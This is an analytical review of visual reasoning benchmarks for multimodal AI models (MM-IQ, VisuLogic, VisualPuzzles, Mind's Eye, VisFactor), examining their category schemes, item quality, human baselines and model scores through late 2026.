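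The evidence on visual errors by paradigm is even weaker. Cai and colleagues report that all three models often misread items in logical operation, temporal movement and spatial relationship, which they attribute to more complex pictures. With ten responses per paradigm, a single response changes a proportion by at least ten points. They also say that Claude did poorly on spatial relationship, but its 27.7% there was slightly above its overall score. Even when a model describes a picture incorrectly, that mistake may not have caused its wrong answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues list MM-IQ among the benchmarks that don't assess perception because it has no separate questions about what the panels show.

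### How researchers have used MM-IQ since

A later version of the MM-IQ paper reports a best model score of 33.2%, higher than any from 2024. By the guessing formula, that corresponds to solving about 11% of the puzzles and guessing on the rest. The paper also adds a training set of 4,776 puzzles and a fairly small model trained on them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Cai and colleagues report that this model was competitive with the best they had tested. But a guess on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time, so this kind of training sometimes strengthens faulty reasoning that happened to lead to the right answer.

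*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), a study of problems from primary education, still cites MM-IQ's early results of 33% for models and 51% for people. Current models are several generations newer than the ones tested, so these figures don't show how they compare with people.

The eight paradigms have lasted less well than the total score. *MCD* (2026), a paper on how models learn from examples in a prompt, uses MM-IQ as one of seven benchmarks and adopts its ordinary accuracy measure, but describes its contents as visual analogies, pattern completion, spatial reasoning and abstract rule induction. These four classes mix formats with mental operations, and only spatial reasoning resembles one of the original paradigms.

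Sule and colleagues translated 2,268 MM-IQ items into Turkish, using 2,168 for training and 100 for testing. Their best training mixture combined MM-IQ with PuzzleVQA, a set of easier visual puzzles, and raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8% on 400 items drawn equally from MM-IQ and three other sources. The final score is not directly comparable to MM-IQ's human average, which is similar, because only a quarter of the test items came from MM-IQ. Models also did much better on the easier puzzles than on IQ-style ones, so much of the gain may have come from the other sources.

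A random sample of 100 MM-IQ items would contain only one or two concrete-object items and one or two visual-instruction items, too few to draw conclusions about either paradigm. Sule and colleagues describe MM-IQ as 2,710 test questions and don't mention the separate training set, so the MM-IQ items they used for training may well come from the public test set. Anyone testing a model trained on those items against the full benchmark would have to remove them first.

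## VisuLogic: categories that follow the visible property that changes

VisuLogic, another benchmark from 2025, has 1,000 four-option items in six categories. Four categories are based on properties that can vary from panel to panel: the number of elements, their positions, how figures combine, and the kind of outline they have. The fifth covers solids, and the sixth, "other", holds the remaining items, whereas MM-IQ's eight categories have to cover every item.

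### The six categories

| Category | Share | What the rule concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 35.3% | Numbers of points, lines, angles and so on | The panels have three, four and five enclosed areas, so the next has six |
| Spatial | 23.1% | Folding, unfolding and combining solids | A flat cardboard pattern folds into one of four boxes |
| Position | 13.6% | Shifting, turning or mirroring elements that otherwise stay the same | An L-shape makes a quarter turn in each panel |
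| Style | 9.0% | Overlaying, subtracting or comparing figures | The third panel keeps only the lines that the first two don't share |
| Attribute | 8.2% | Symmetry, curvature, and whether outlines are open or closed | Open and closed outlines alternate |
| Other | 10.8% | Letters, digits, special characters and anything ambiguous | The panels show A, C and E, so the next shows G |

Annotators tagged each question with the reasoning skill it seemed to need. The team then merged the tags into the five main categories. Reviewers checked every question and moved ambiguous ones to "other". *VisuLogic* gives no figure for how often two annotators agreed.

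Moving ambiguous items out should make the other categories cleaner, but some rules fit two definitions equally well. *重庆市2025年度公开考试录用公务员公共科目考试大纲*, the official syllabus for a 2025 civil service exam in Chongqing, China, includes a good example. Every figure in a row is symmetrical, and the axis of symmetry turns 45 degrees clockwise from one figure to the next. Symmetry is an attribute, but turning is a change of position, so an annotator could defend either label.

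### What "other" contains

The "other" category has 108 items, more than style (90) or attribute (82). It combines letter and digit puzzles, which no other category covers, with ambiguous items, which fit more than one. Adding a category like "Text-Letter-Number" in *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) would cover the letter and digit puzzles, but the ambiguous items would remain because the existing categories overlap. The published shares don't show how many items belong to each group.

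Some common rules also don't clearly fit any of the five main categories. One is fitting flat pieces together into a figure, because the spatial category is about solids. Rules based on a fixed arrangement are also hard to place, because the position category is about movement. In one item from the Chongqing syllabus, for example, the solver sorts six figures into two groups by how line segments lie relative to closed shapes. Annotators would have to stretch a category's definition or label such puzzles "other".

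Nine tenths of the items fit one of the five main categories, which is respectable for so few categories. But a good fit was likely, because the team derived the categories from the same puzzles it then sorted. Sorting a new collection and seeing how much ends up in "other" would be a fairer test of completeness.

Scores in the "other" category are hard to interpret. People scored lowest there (44.2%), while OpenAI's o3 scored 41.9% on it and only 24.2% on quantity. Models may read letters more easily than unfamiliar shapes.

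### The resemblance to exam guides

China's civil service exam includes figure puzzles, and candidates prepare with notes that classify them. Several sets of such notes are on 导图社区, a Chinese site where users share mind maps. They have no official standing, but they show how candidates learn to approach the puzzles. 导图社区's *图形推理* (2022) ("figure reasoning") ties each class to a cue that a solver can see at a glance:

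- If the panels contain the same elements, look for a position rule: shifting, turning or flipping.
- If the elements are similar, look for a style rule, such as adding or subtracting lines, or keeping only the shared or only the differing ones.
- If they are neither the same nor similar, look for an attribute rule: symmetry, straight or curved lines, open or closed outlines.

Another set, 导图社区's *第一章 图形推理*, gives the same cues for position and style. A third set, 导图社区's *图形推理公考判断推理* (2022), separates rule-finding puzzles from reconstruction puzzles, such as folding boxes and cutting sections through solids. Qian and colleagues, who took their puzzles from exam materials, also include quantity, in a category they named "Position-Style-Attribute-Count".

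VisuLogic's categories closely match these classes. The attribute category is the strongest evidence of a link, because both VisuLogic and the notes group symmetry, curvature and openness, which is not an obvious combination. The categories therefore probably come from exam preparation, but nobody has documented this. The paper describes its sources only as "publicly available online resources" and mentions no exam guide.

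VisuLogic's categories may have come from exam-preparation platforms. *Human-Aligned Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,759 figure puzzles from the same exam, reports that these platforms link each question to a "knowledge point". The VisuLogic team collected metadata along with its questions, so its annotators may have seen such labels. The Chongqing syllabus doesn't use the classes and requires candidates only to find the rule, so the classification seems to come from exam preparation rather than from the examiners.

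*OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of spatial reasoning, divides pattern recognition into style, quantity, attributes and location, with nearly the same definitions as VisuLogic. It puts folding and cross-sections in a separate group. Its style category also includes filling in missing parts and inverting black and white. The exam notes list similar rules under style, but VisuLogic's definition doesn't mention them, so it is more likely that the two benchmarks drew on a common source than that one copied the other.

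The origin of the classes matters because exam guides use them to suggest which rule to try first. For puzzles with black cells in a grid, the 2022 notes on figure reasoning advise trying movement first if the number of black cells stays the same, and a rule for combining panels if it changes. This is good advice for someone with a minute per question, but it would work even if the classes only looked different on the page and all drew on the same abilities.

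### Whether a description can replace the picture

The VisuLogic team wanted puzzles that a model could not solve by reasoning from a verbal description of the picture. To check this, they had GPT-4o describe each picture and gave the descriptions to eight language models. The best, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 28.0%, and the worst 22.8%, while random guessing gave 24.9%. The team concluded that reasoning from text alone is not enough.

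This conclusion is too strong, because models that were given the pictures did no better. The best model without special training scored 28.1%, and GPT-4o itself scored 26.3%. The descriptions may have left out vital details, or the puzzles may have been too hard for these models in any form.

Some of GPT-4o's descriptions were bad. It described one solid as "a transparent cylinder with a rectangular top and bottom", which would be little help in choosing the solid's unfolded surface. On MARVEL, descriptions that people had corrected helped GPT-4V a lot. The VisuLogic test therefore shows that GPT-4o's descriptions were inadequate, but it doesn't show that words are inadequate for describing the puzzles.

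The text-only models averaged about 30% on "other" items and 22.5% on spatial items. This may be because a text description loses less information about a letter than about a folded box. However, all eight models read the same descriptions and scored close to chance, so the difference may not mean much.

### What hints did for people

Hints helped people more in some categories than in others. GPT-4o wrote a hint for each item from the reference solution, and people checked that it didn't give the answer away. With hints, overall human accuracy rose from 51.4% to 83.6%. It reached 100% on position items and 95.7% on attribute items, but rose only from 52.7% to 68.5% on spatial items, the smallest gain of any category.

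This suggests that spatial items are hard for a different reason. In a position puzzle, the main difficulty is noticing that the shape is turning. In a folding puzzle, as in some of MM-IQ's 3D items, the solver usually knows the task from the start, and the hard part is doing the folding mentally.

The same hints raised four models' scores by 4 to 9 points. The percentages with hints are consistent with a test of only 200 items, 13 of them in the style category, while the scores without hints come from all 1,000. The models' gains by category are therefore too noisy to use.

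### Scores up to November 2026

The human baseline comes from 100 graduate students in science and engineering, who each answered ten random items with two to five minutes per item. They scored 71.1% on position and between 44% and 53% on the other categories. Most of the differences among those other categories are within the margin of error.

Models have come a long way since the first tests. Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, list these scores as of November 2026:

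| Solver | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Vis2State | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.6% |

The scores for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude are not broken down by category, and they come from a ByteDance model card, so the test conditions may have differed. Newer models from these companies may well do better. The system at 49.1% is about level with the average student in the sample, because the 2.3-point gap is well within the margin of error for 1,000 answers on each side.

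### The Vis2State experiment

Vis2State runs an existing model without further training. At each step, the model can inspect the picture with simple tools that crop it, measure colors or show edges. It can instead write down the puzzle's facts as structured text, called the state, together with a program that computes a result from them, or it can submit an answer. The program has no access to the picture, so the model can correct a misread fact without rewriting the program, or fix the program without changing the facts.

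In one VisuLogic item, the solver has to divide six figures into two groups. The model recorded the number of straight line segments in each figure as 12, 10, 12, 10, 12 and 10. Its program then grouped the figures by count, with 1, 3 and 5 in one group and 2, 4 and 6 in the other, which matched the correct option.

Jin and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and repeated the test with GLM-5.3-Flash. The gains below are in percentage points over the same model reasoning step by step without tools.

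| Category | Items | DeepSeek alone | DeepSeek with Vis2State | DeepSeek's gain | GLM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 136 | 38.2% | 68.4% | +30 | +10 |
| Style | 90 | 23.3% | 46.7% | +23 | +27 |
| Quantity | 353 | 34.0% | 47.9% | +14 | +9 |
| Attribute | 82 | 32.9% | 45.1% | +12 | −1 |
| Other | 108 | 44.4% | 53.7% | +9 | +9 |
| Spatial | 231 | 37.7% | 39.8% | +2 | 0 |

DeepSeek started at almost the same level on position and spatial items, then solved 41 more position items but only five more spatial ones. If the two categories measured the same thing, the same method should have helped both about equally. The difference is too large to be luck, and GLM didn't improve on spatial items either. This is some of the better evidence that a puzzle category can reflect a real difference in a model's abilities, partly because these scores, unlike most earlier ones, are well above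 chance.

The evidence for the rest of the scheme is weaker. Position stood out only for DeepSeek, since GLM gained about as much on quantity and "other" as on position. Style scores rose a lot with both models, but attribute scores rose with only one, and both categories have fewer than 100 items. The results therefore support separating solids from everything else, which matches the exam notes' distinction between reconstruction and rule-finding, but they don't show that the scheme measures five or six separate abilities.

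Even the spatial result may be due to the tools. Cropping and measuring colors help the model find a black cell in a grid, and a program can easily move that cell. None of the tools folds a box or turns a solid, so for those puzzles the model has to work out from a drawing which faces touch and which way their markings point, then write a program that keeps track of both. A tool for handling solids might have produced a large gain. If so, the gains reflect how well the tools suit each kind of puzzle, rather than how the model's abilities divide.

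Extra computation is another possible explanation. With Vis2State, the model can make up to 22 calls per puzzle, and some puzzles may benefit more than others from repeated attempts. When Jin and colleagues tested parts of the method on VisuLogic as a whole, DeepSeek scored 43.0% with the inspection tools alone, 43.1% with inspection and programs, and 49.1% when it also had to write down the state. They don't report these scores by category, so it is unclear which part produced the gain on position.

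Even with hints, people missed almost a third of the spatial items, so flawed items could also limit the gains. But they can't be the whole explanation, because people without hints scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek with Vis2State.

Training had a different effect from tools. After the VisuLogic team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on 4,296 similar puzzles, its spatial score rose from 20.9% to 33.8%, while its position score rose only from 25.2% to 29.4%. These scores are close to what random guessing would give, and the first spatial score was probably low by chance, but they are a reason not to conclude that models can't improve on spatial puzzles.

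OmniSpatial provides a rough independent check. o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 8 to 12 points higher on its pattern-recognition items than on its geometric ones, which include folding and mental rotation. But o4-mini scored slightly higher on the geometric items, and judging by the percentages, there are only about 100 pattern-recognition items. Zhang and colleagues used no tools like those in Vis2State, so such tools can't explain this gap, if it is real.

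## VisualPuzzles: categories that follow the type of inference

Song and colleagues sorted the 1,168 four-option items in VisualPuzzles by the kind of reasoning a solver needs rather than by what changes in the pictures. Annotators gave each item the one category that best described its main type of reasoning.

| Category | Items | What the solver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 262 | Follows or devises a step-by-step procedure | Count how many more triangles than squares a figure has |
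| Analogical | 211 | Finds the relation in one pair and carries it over to another | Bread goes with a knife, so a log goes with an axe |
| Deductive | 200 | Draws a conclusion from given premises | Use a diagram of who eats whom in a pond to work out what happens if one species dies out |
| Inductive | 209 | Generalizes a rule from instances | A line moves around a hexagon from panel to panel, and the solver picks the next panel |
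| Spatial | 286 | Visualizes and manipulates shapes, distances or orientations | Choose the flat pattern that folds into a given cube |

The first four categories are kinds of inference, but the fifth, spatial reasoning, is defined by its subject matter. People can reason about shapes and directions by induction, by deduction or by following a procedure, so most spatial items would also fit another category. For example, two items require telling left from right and then counting, but they have different labels. The one that asks how many left hands appear in a row of drawings is labeled algorithmic, and the one that asks how many children in a line are holding someone's hand with their right hand is labeled spatial.

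Other researchers mix the two in the same way. *Reasoning or Pattern Matching?* (2026), a survey of visual puzzle benchmarks, sorts them by nearly the same five types. LogicVista, one of the benchmarks in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), includes numerical, spatial and mechanical reasoning alongside induction and deduction. MME-Reasoning is more consistent. According to *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), it covers deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the most likely explanation).

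Many VisualPuzzles items also have no hidden rule. In algorithmic, deductive and many spatial items, the solver only has to carry out the task stated in the question. The analogical and inductive categories, where the main task is to find an unstated relation, contain 420 items, or 36% of the total. A model could therefore do fairly well on VisualPuzzles without being good at puzzles like Raven's matrices.

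### Where a folding item and a matrix could go

In one item, a boy folds a sheet of paper into a plane, punches a hole through it and unfolds it. The solver sees the folds and must say how many holes the sheet has. The answer is eight, because the punch went through eight layers.

Song and colleagues label this item spatial, since a solver would probably picture the folds. But a solver could also follow a step-by-step procedure, counting the layers at the punched point after each fold. A sheet folded in half three times, for instance, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 layers. The item is also deductive, because the number of holes follows from the folds shown.

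A matrix is just as hard to assign to a single category. Suppose the panels in each row of a 3-by-3 matrix contain one, two and three dots, and the last panel is missing. Working out the rule from the complete rows is induction, carrying the relation over from a complete row to the incomplete one is analogy, and applying the rule to the last panel is deduction.

Two of the published examples show how similar inductive and analogical items can be. The hexagon item in the table, a single row of panels, is labeled inductive. An item with two rows of three figures, one with straight lines and one with curves, is labeled analogical. Both require the solver to find an unstated rule and use it to fill a gap, so the number of rows may have determined the label. The paper does not report how often two annotators chose the same category.

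### Testing whether the items need specialist knowledge

VisualPuzzles is mainly meant to measure reasoning separately from specialist knowledge. To check whether it does, Song and colleagues compared it with MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. They drew 50 random items from each and had GPT-4o write a checklist of questions about the concepts needed to solve each item. Two people then corrected the checklists, removing questions that were unnecessary, repeated or about skill rather than knowledge, and agreed 87.8% of the time.

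MMMU items needed 3.9 checklist questions on average, and VisualPuzzles items needed 1.1. The questions also differed in kind, as one for MMMU was about Arbitrage Pricing Theory, a model from finance, while one for VisualPuzzles was about the meaning of distance in geometry. Many models answered over 90% of the VisualPuzzles questions correctly, but most answered less than 60% of the MMMU questions correctly.

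Among open models, checklist scores had a correlation of 0.8 with benchmark scores on MMMU and 0.4 on VisualPuzzles. This fits the idea that knowledge matters less in VisualPuzzles. However, if nearly every model knows the required facts, checklist scores vary little, which can lower the correlation by itself. Many of the open models also scored near chance on the puzzles, which would lower it further.

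The test is good evidence that VisualPuzzles needs less academic knowledge than MMMU, but a comparison with MM-IQ or a set of matrices would have been more demanding. VisualPuzzles also requires everyday knowledge, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. For example, matching a log with an axe requires knowing what an axe is for.

Leaving skills out of the checklists also makes some items look less specialized than they are. In one item, a girl colors some squares of a rectangle black and writes in each white square how many black squares it touches. The solver has to find the largest possible sum for a rectangle of 2,018 squares. Each border between a black and a white square adds one to the sum, so a checkerboard pattern is best. Since 1,009 is prime, the rectangle can only be 1 by 2,018 or 2 by 1,009, and the second has more borders:

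$$1{,}009 + 2 \times 1{,}008 = 3{,}025.$$

The concepts are elementary, but practice in competition mathematics would help a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose 3,025 and got full credit, although its final explanation, that 55 × 55 = 3,025, has nothing to do with the puzzle.

### Similar totals, different profiles

The best model that Song and colleagues tested in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 57.0%. About 95% of their 70 volunteers did better (the 5th percentile was 57.5%). Models have since come much closer to the median person, who scored 75.0%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, measured 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still the highest score for a model without added tools in Jin and colleagues' November 2026 comparison. With 1,168 items, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so Gemini is roughly level with the median. Another table in the VisualPuzzles paper gives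 80.1% for people, which would leave a clearer gap, though newer models may well have closed it.

Gemini has only an overall score, but Jin and colleagues give category scores for two other recent models. The last column gives DeepSeek's scores with Vis2State's tools and programs.

| Category | People, 5th percentile | People, median | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek with Vis2State |
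|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 68.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
| Analogical | 25.0% | 66.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% |
| Deductive | 37.0% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 92.5% |
| Inductive | 0.0% | 50.0% | 35.4% | 38.8% | 47.4% |
| Spatial | 59.1% | 90.0% | 56.3% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Overall | 57.5% | 75.0% | 67.2% | 61.6% | 75.0% |

With Vis2State, DeepSeek has the same overall score as the median person, but it is 24 points behind on spatial items and more than 10 points ahead on deductive and analogical ones. Its total is therefore a poor guide to how well it reads a folding diagram. Without tools, DeepSeek is 13 points behind overall but slightly ahead on deduction, so its deficit comes from the other categories, especially spatial reasoning.

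An overall score can also hide differences between versions of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 45.0%, and its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, scored 42.2%. The thinking version scored 11 points higher on analogies but 6 to 9 points lower on algorithmic, deductive and spatial items.

Song and colleagues overlooked some of these differences when they wrote that models fell below even the 5th percentile of people in the separate categories. Their results show this for every model only on algorithmic and spatial items. On deductive items, o4-mini scored 75.5%, about twice the human score at the 5th percentile, and on analogies it scored 68.7%, above the human median.

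### Why the inductive scores are hard to interpret

Without tools, DeepSeek scores lowest on inductive items, but people also do worst on these. The model is 11 points below the median person on induction and 42 points below on spatial items, so its main weakness compared with people is spatial reasoning. A developer who looked only at the model's own scores would probably work on induction first.

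It is unclear what the inductive score measures, because the median person scores only 50%. By the guessing formula used for MM-IQ, that means knowing only a third of the answers. The items may be difficult but sound, or they may be flawed. A model that scores 50% matches the median person but may still fail to find most of the rules.

The difficulty labels don't settle this. Annotators labeled 127 of the 209 inductive items (61%) as hard, compared with 3% to 12% of the items in each other category. "Hard" means the annotator needed more than five minutes or gave up, and people give up on flawed puzzles as well as difficult ones. The volunteers spent an average of 78 seconds per puzzle across the benchmark, so some may not have spent long enough on the inductive items.

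Some answer keys may also be imprecise. One odd-one-out item shows four hexagons, each containing curves and a black dot. VisualPuzzles explains that the dot and curves in the correct option "are positioned differently" from those in the others, which is not a precise rule that a solver could check.

On the other hand, the 95th percentile on inductive items is 81.6%, so some people agreed with the answer keys most of the time. This is weaker evidence for the items' quality than it seems. Each volunteer saw only a random subset of the puzzles, and a 5th percentile of 0% suggests that some saw very few inductive ones, since even someone guessing on ten items would get them all wrong only about 6% of the time. If so, luck could account for some of the high scores too.

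The categories also differ in the format of their answer options. Almost all inductive items (204 of 209) have pictures as options, while 89% of algorithmic items have text. Song and colleagues found that human accuracy fell from 92% on easy items to 40% on hard ones when the options were pictures, but only from 93% to 73% when they were text. They conclude that picture options make a puzzle harder. But 127 of the 145 hard items with picture options are inductive, so induction could explain the larger drop. Comparing picture and text options within the spatial category, which has plenty of both, would be a fairer test.

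The analogical category has a similar problem with its sources. VisualPuzzles took 194 items from VASR, a collection of analogies between photographs. These items probably all went into the analogical category, in which case they make up 92% of it. The category's score would then mostly measure how well a solver understands relations between photographed scenes, which is rather different from comparing abstract shapes.

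### Whether the categories measure different kinds of reasoning

Scores on algorithmic and deductive items were almost perfectly correlated (0.94) across the models Song and colleagues tested. They suggest that models may use the same superficial shortcuts in both categories, whereas people may rely on separate mental processes. Their evidence about people comes from other studies, not from their own volunteers' scores. A simpler explanation is that the two categories overlap, because following a stated procedure is largely deduction. The correlation may also arise because both categories have mostly text options and because better models tend to do better on everything.

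Correlations between other categories were as low as 0.11, which could mean that those categories measure different abilities. However, nearly every model scored close to 25% on inductive items in 2025, so correlations with that category are uninformative. The newer models score well enough for a more useful check, if researchers publish category scores for enough of them.

Errors in reading the picture can lower the score in any of the categories. Jin and colleagues attributed 54.8% of DeepSeek's 449 wrong answers on VisualPuzzles to perception. Song and colleagues had attributed only 21% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors to perception and 56% to reasoning. These shares are not directly comparable, because the models and methods differ and DeepSeek did most of the classification of its own errors. Still, some errors are clearly perceptual. One item asks for the shortest walk along a grid that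 spells "weekly". DeepSeek put three of the letters in the wrong places and then added up the distances between them.

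## Mind's Eye and VisFactor: categories taken from human ability testing

Like VisualPuzzles, Mind's Eye sorts its items by the mental operation a solver should need. Sinha and colleagues based the categories on research into the structure of human abilities. VisFactor, a benchmark first released in 2025, stays closer to that research because it adapts existing psychological tests for models. The categories in both benchmarks describe differences between people, which may not match the differences between models.

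### Three categories and eight tasks

In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a survey of factor-analytic studies of human abilities. He arranged the abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, a few broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. One of the broad abilities is fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems. Sinha and colleagues divide its visual side into three parts:

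- abstraction: finding a rule or pattern that different pictures share;
- relation: matching the parts of one picture with the parts of another;
- transformation: turning, folding or assembling shapes in the mind.

Carroll did not find these three factors. He counted induction, which resembles abstraction, as part of fluid intelligence, but he placed mental rotation and paper folding under a separate broad ability, visual perception. The link between transformation and fluid intelligence is therefore an interpretation by Sinha and colleagues.

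Each category has two or three tasks. The last column gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study.

| Category | Task | What the solver does | Chance | People | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Visual relation abstraction | Finds the one figure of six that lacks a shared property, such as being convex | 17% | 68% | 29% |
| Abstraction | Hierarchical pattern equivalence | Finds the one drawing of four that has no nested, repeating structure | 25% | 88% | 20% |
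| Relation | Dynamic structural correspondence | Sees two shapes change over four frames and picks the fifth frame | 25% | 81% | 30% |
| Relation | Visual conceptual slippage | Finds the one panel of six that breaks a rule, such as equal spacing | 17% | 87% | 35% |
| Relation | Symmetric structures | Finds the one line drawing of four that isn't symmetrical | 25% | 78% | 31% |
| Transformation | Mental transformation | Picks the option that shows a figure made of cubes after a rotation | 25% | 81% | 36% |
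| Transformation | Paper folding | Picks the unfolded sheet with holes in the right places | 25% | 80% | 31% |
| Transformation | Mental composition | Picks the solid that a flat pattern folds into | 25% | 82% | 52% |

Abstraction and relation are hard to tell apart here. Four of the tasks are odd-one-out puzzles with almost identical instructions, yet two count as abstraction and two as relation. Symmetry is a possible rule in three of the four, so an item with five symmetrical figures and one asymmetrical figure could belong to either the visual relation abstraction task or the visual conceptual slippage task, which are in different categories.

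### Reading the q-matrix

A q-matrix is a table that lists which skills each task should need. Test designers use it to work out from a pattern of right and wrong answers which skills a person has. The q-matrix for Mind's Eye has eight tasks and six skills. This is most of it:

| Task | Mental rotation | Folding | Relational mapping | Symmetry | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental transformation | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
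| Paper folding | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Visual relation abstraction | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Hierarchical pattern equivalence | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Symmetric structures | | | | ✓ | |
| Mental composition | | | | | ✓ |

Each row shows what a task requires, and each column shows which tasks provide evidence about a skill. Let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if task $j$ needs skill $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha_k$ be 1 if the solver has skill $k$. In the simplest model, the solver has everything that task $j$ requires when

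$$\eta_j = \prod_k \alpha_k^{q_{jk}} = 1.$$

The matrix implies that someone who understands symmetry but can't rotate shapes mentally should solve the symmetry task but have to guess on mental transformation. It also implies that anyone who can do mental transformation or paper folding should manage the symmetry task, which needs only one of the skills those tasks require. People averaged about 80% on all three tasks, but these averages neither confirm nor refute this because they don't show whether the same people succeeded on each.

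Some entries in the matrix look doubtful. Mental composition requires folding a flat pattern into a solid, but the matrix lists folding only for the paper folding task. A low score on that task could therefore reflect poor folding or anything else peculiar to the task.

The matrix also fits the three categories poorly. Sinha and colleagues write that it maps tasks to abstraction, relation and transformation, but its columns are six other skills. They describe visual relation abstraction as a pure abstraction task, while the matrix lists it under relational mapping and symmetry. They reasonably call the matrix a hypothesis, because it records their judgment about what solvers do.

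### Controls and a worked rotation item

Computer programs draw all the items and vary features that should affect difficulty, such as the number of folds, independently of surface features such as layout. Researchers can then see whether a solver struggles with the reasoning or with the look of the picture. This separation is incomplete in mental composition, where easy items have simple solids in one color and hard items have complex solids in misleading colors. Either the shapes or the colors could explain a drop in accuracy.

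The wrong options are supposed to reveal particular errors. Suppose a mental transformation item shows four cubes. The yellow cube is to the right of the red one, the green cube is behind the yellow one, and the blue cube is on top of the green one. The solver has to find the same figure after a rotation:

- **A:** Yellow is behind red, green is to the left of yellow, and blue is on top of green.
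- **B:** Yellow is behind red, green is to the right of yellow, and blue is on top of green.
- **C:** The shape is the same as in A, but yellow and green have swapped places.
- **D:** The figure is the same as in A, except that blue is to the left of green instead of on top.

The answer is A, which is the original rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise as seen from above. B is a mirror image, which no rotation can produce. A solver who picks C has followed the shape but not the colors, and one who picks D has probably lost track of the height. Sinha and colleagues also mention distractors with the wrong angle of rotation. These would be a mistake here because the question doesn't specify an angle, so any rotation of the original would be correct.

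In these items, one of the three wrong options is a deliberate lookalike. Random errors would land on it a third of the time, and models' errors were close to that rate in both mental transformation and paper folding. When people erred, they favored the lookalike in paper folding (p = 0.014) and perhaps in mental transformation (p = 0.073). We can therefore learn something from the distractors about how people go wrong, but little about models, which may have been guessing most of the time.

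### What the Mind's Eye scores show

The benchmark has 800 items, 100 for each task, with 200 in abstraction and 300 in each of the other two categories. Thirty adults aged 20 to 40 answered 40 questions each and averaged 81%. The 18 models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3, Llama 3.2, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and older and smaller open models such as BLIP. Most were well behind the state of the art when Sinha and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

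Gemini averaged 33%, GPT-4o 28% and o3 24%, while random guessing would give 23%. Gemini was clearly above the guessing range on only four of the eight tasks. The paper's summary, that the best models stay below 50%, makes these results sound better than they were.

Gemini, the best model, trailed people by 42 points on transformation, 50 on relation and 53 on abstraction. GPT-4o and o3 also came closest to people on transformation. These results contradict Sinha and colleagues' statement that the largest deficits were in transformation and abstraction.

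Mental composition accounts for much of this, and it may not require mental folding. The options are often different kinds of solid, so a solver who recognizes the flat pattern of a cone can pick the cone directly. GPT-4o's explanations in the published examples fit this account, since it succeeded when it recognized the pattern as a cube's and failed when it didn't.

Sinha and colleagues set the difficulty levels using people's answers. An item was easy if all five people who tried it solved it, and hard if at most one did. These labels ensured that human accuracy would decline, and it fell from over 80% on easy items to 25% or less on hard ones. Models stayed between about 20% and 45% at every level. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models lack the basic operations altogether, but the items that people find hard may not be the ones that models find hard.

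The labels also don't fit the human average. Sinha and colleagues classify 32% of the items as easy, 45% as medium and 23% as hard. Even if four of five people solved every medium item and one of five solved every hard item, the average would be

$$0.32 \times 100\% + 0.45 \times 80\% + 0.23 \times 20\% \approx 73\%.$$

People may have averaged 81% because they saw an easier selection.

One result does not depend on the human labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 29.9% of rotations around one axis and 38.9% of rotations around three axes, even though three-axis rotations should be harder. But there were only 36 three-axis items, and the model could have reached either score by guessing.

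The effects of prompting are even less certain. Sinha and colleagues compared a standard prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, with prompts that described the type of task, gave hints or suggested a procedure. They report that these other prompts raised abstraction scores by about 1.3 points and lowered transformation scores by up to 0.9 points. Differences this small could easily be noise. In the scores they publish for six models, however, the average on transformation is higher with the other prompts (29.2% to 30.1%) than with the standard one (28.6%).

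### VisFactor's ten factors

The 1976 Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests contains 72 short tests. Each test belongs to a factor, an ability that psychologists identified through factor analysis. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 20 tests that need pictures but allow written answers. These 20 tests cover ten factors.

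In the latest version of the study, GPT-5.5 scored highest of 39 models with 55.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.0%. Thirty-one university students averaged 78.8% on a sample of the items. The table gives average scores for each factor.

| Factor | Tests | What the solver does | Students | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 2 | Tells a turned shape from a different one | 91% | 42% |
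| Spatial scanning | 2 | Finds a route through a map or a tangle of lines | 76% | 18% |
| Visualization | 3 | Folds, unfolds or assembles shapes | 72% | 61% |
| Closure flexibility | 3 | Finds or copies a simple figure within a pattern | 73% | 59% |
| Closure speed | 3 | Names an object or word with parts missing | 69% | 15% |
| Perceptual speed | 1 | Finds identical pictures | 92% | 47% |
| Visual memory | 3 | Recognizes shapes and maps, or recalls where buildings were | 95% | 85% |
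| Associative memory | 1 | Recalls which number went with a picture | 100% | 100% |
| Induction | 1 | Finds the rules behind groups of figures and sorts new ones | 72% | 61% |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | Checks whether overlapping circles show how groups of things are related | 52% | 93% |

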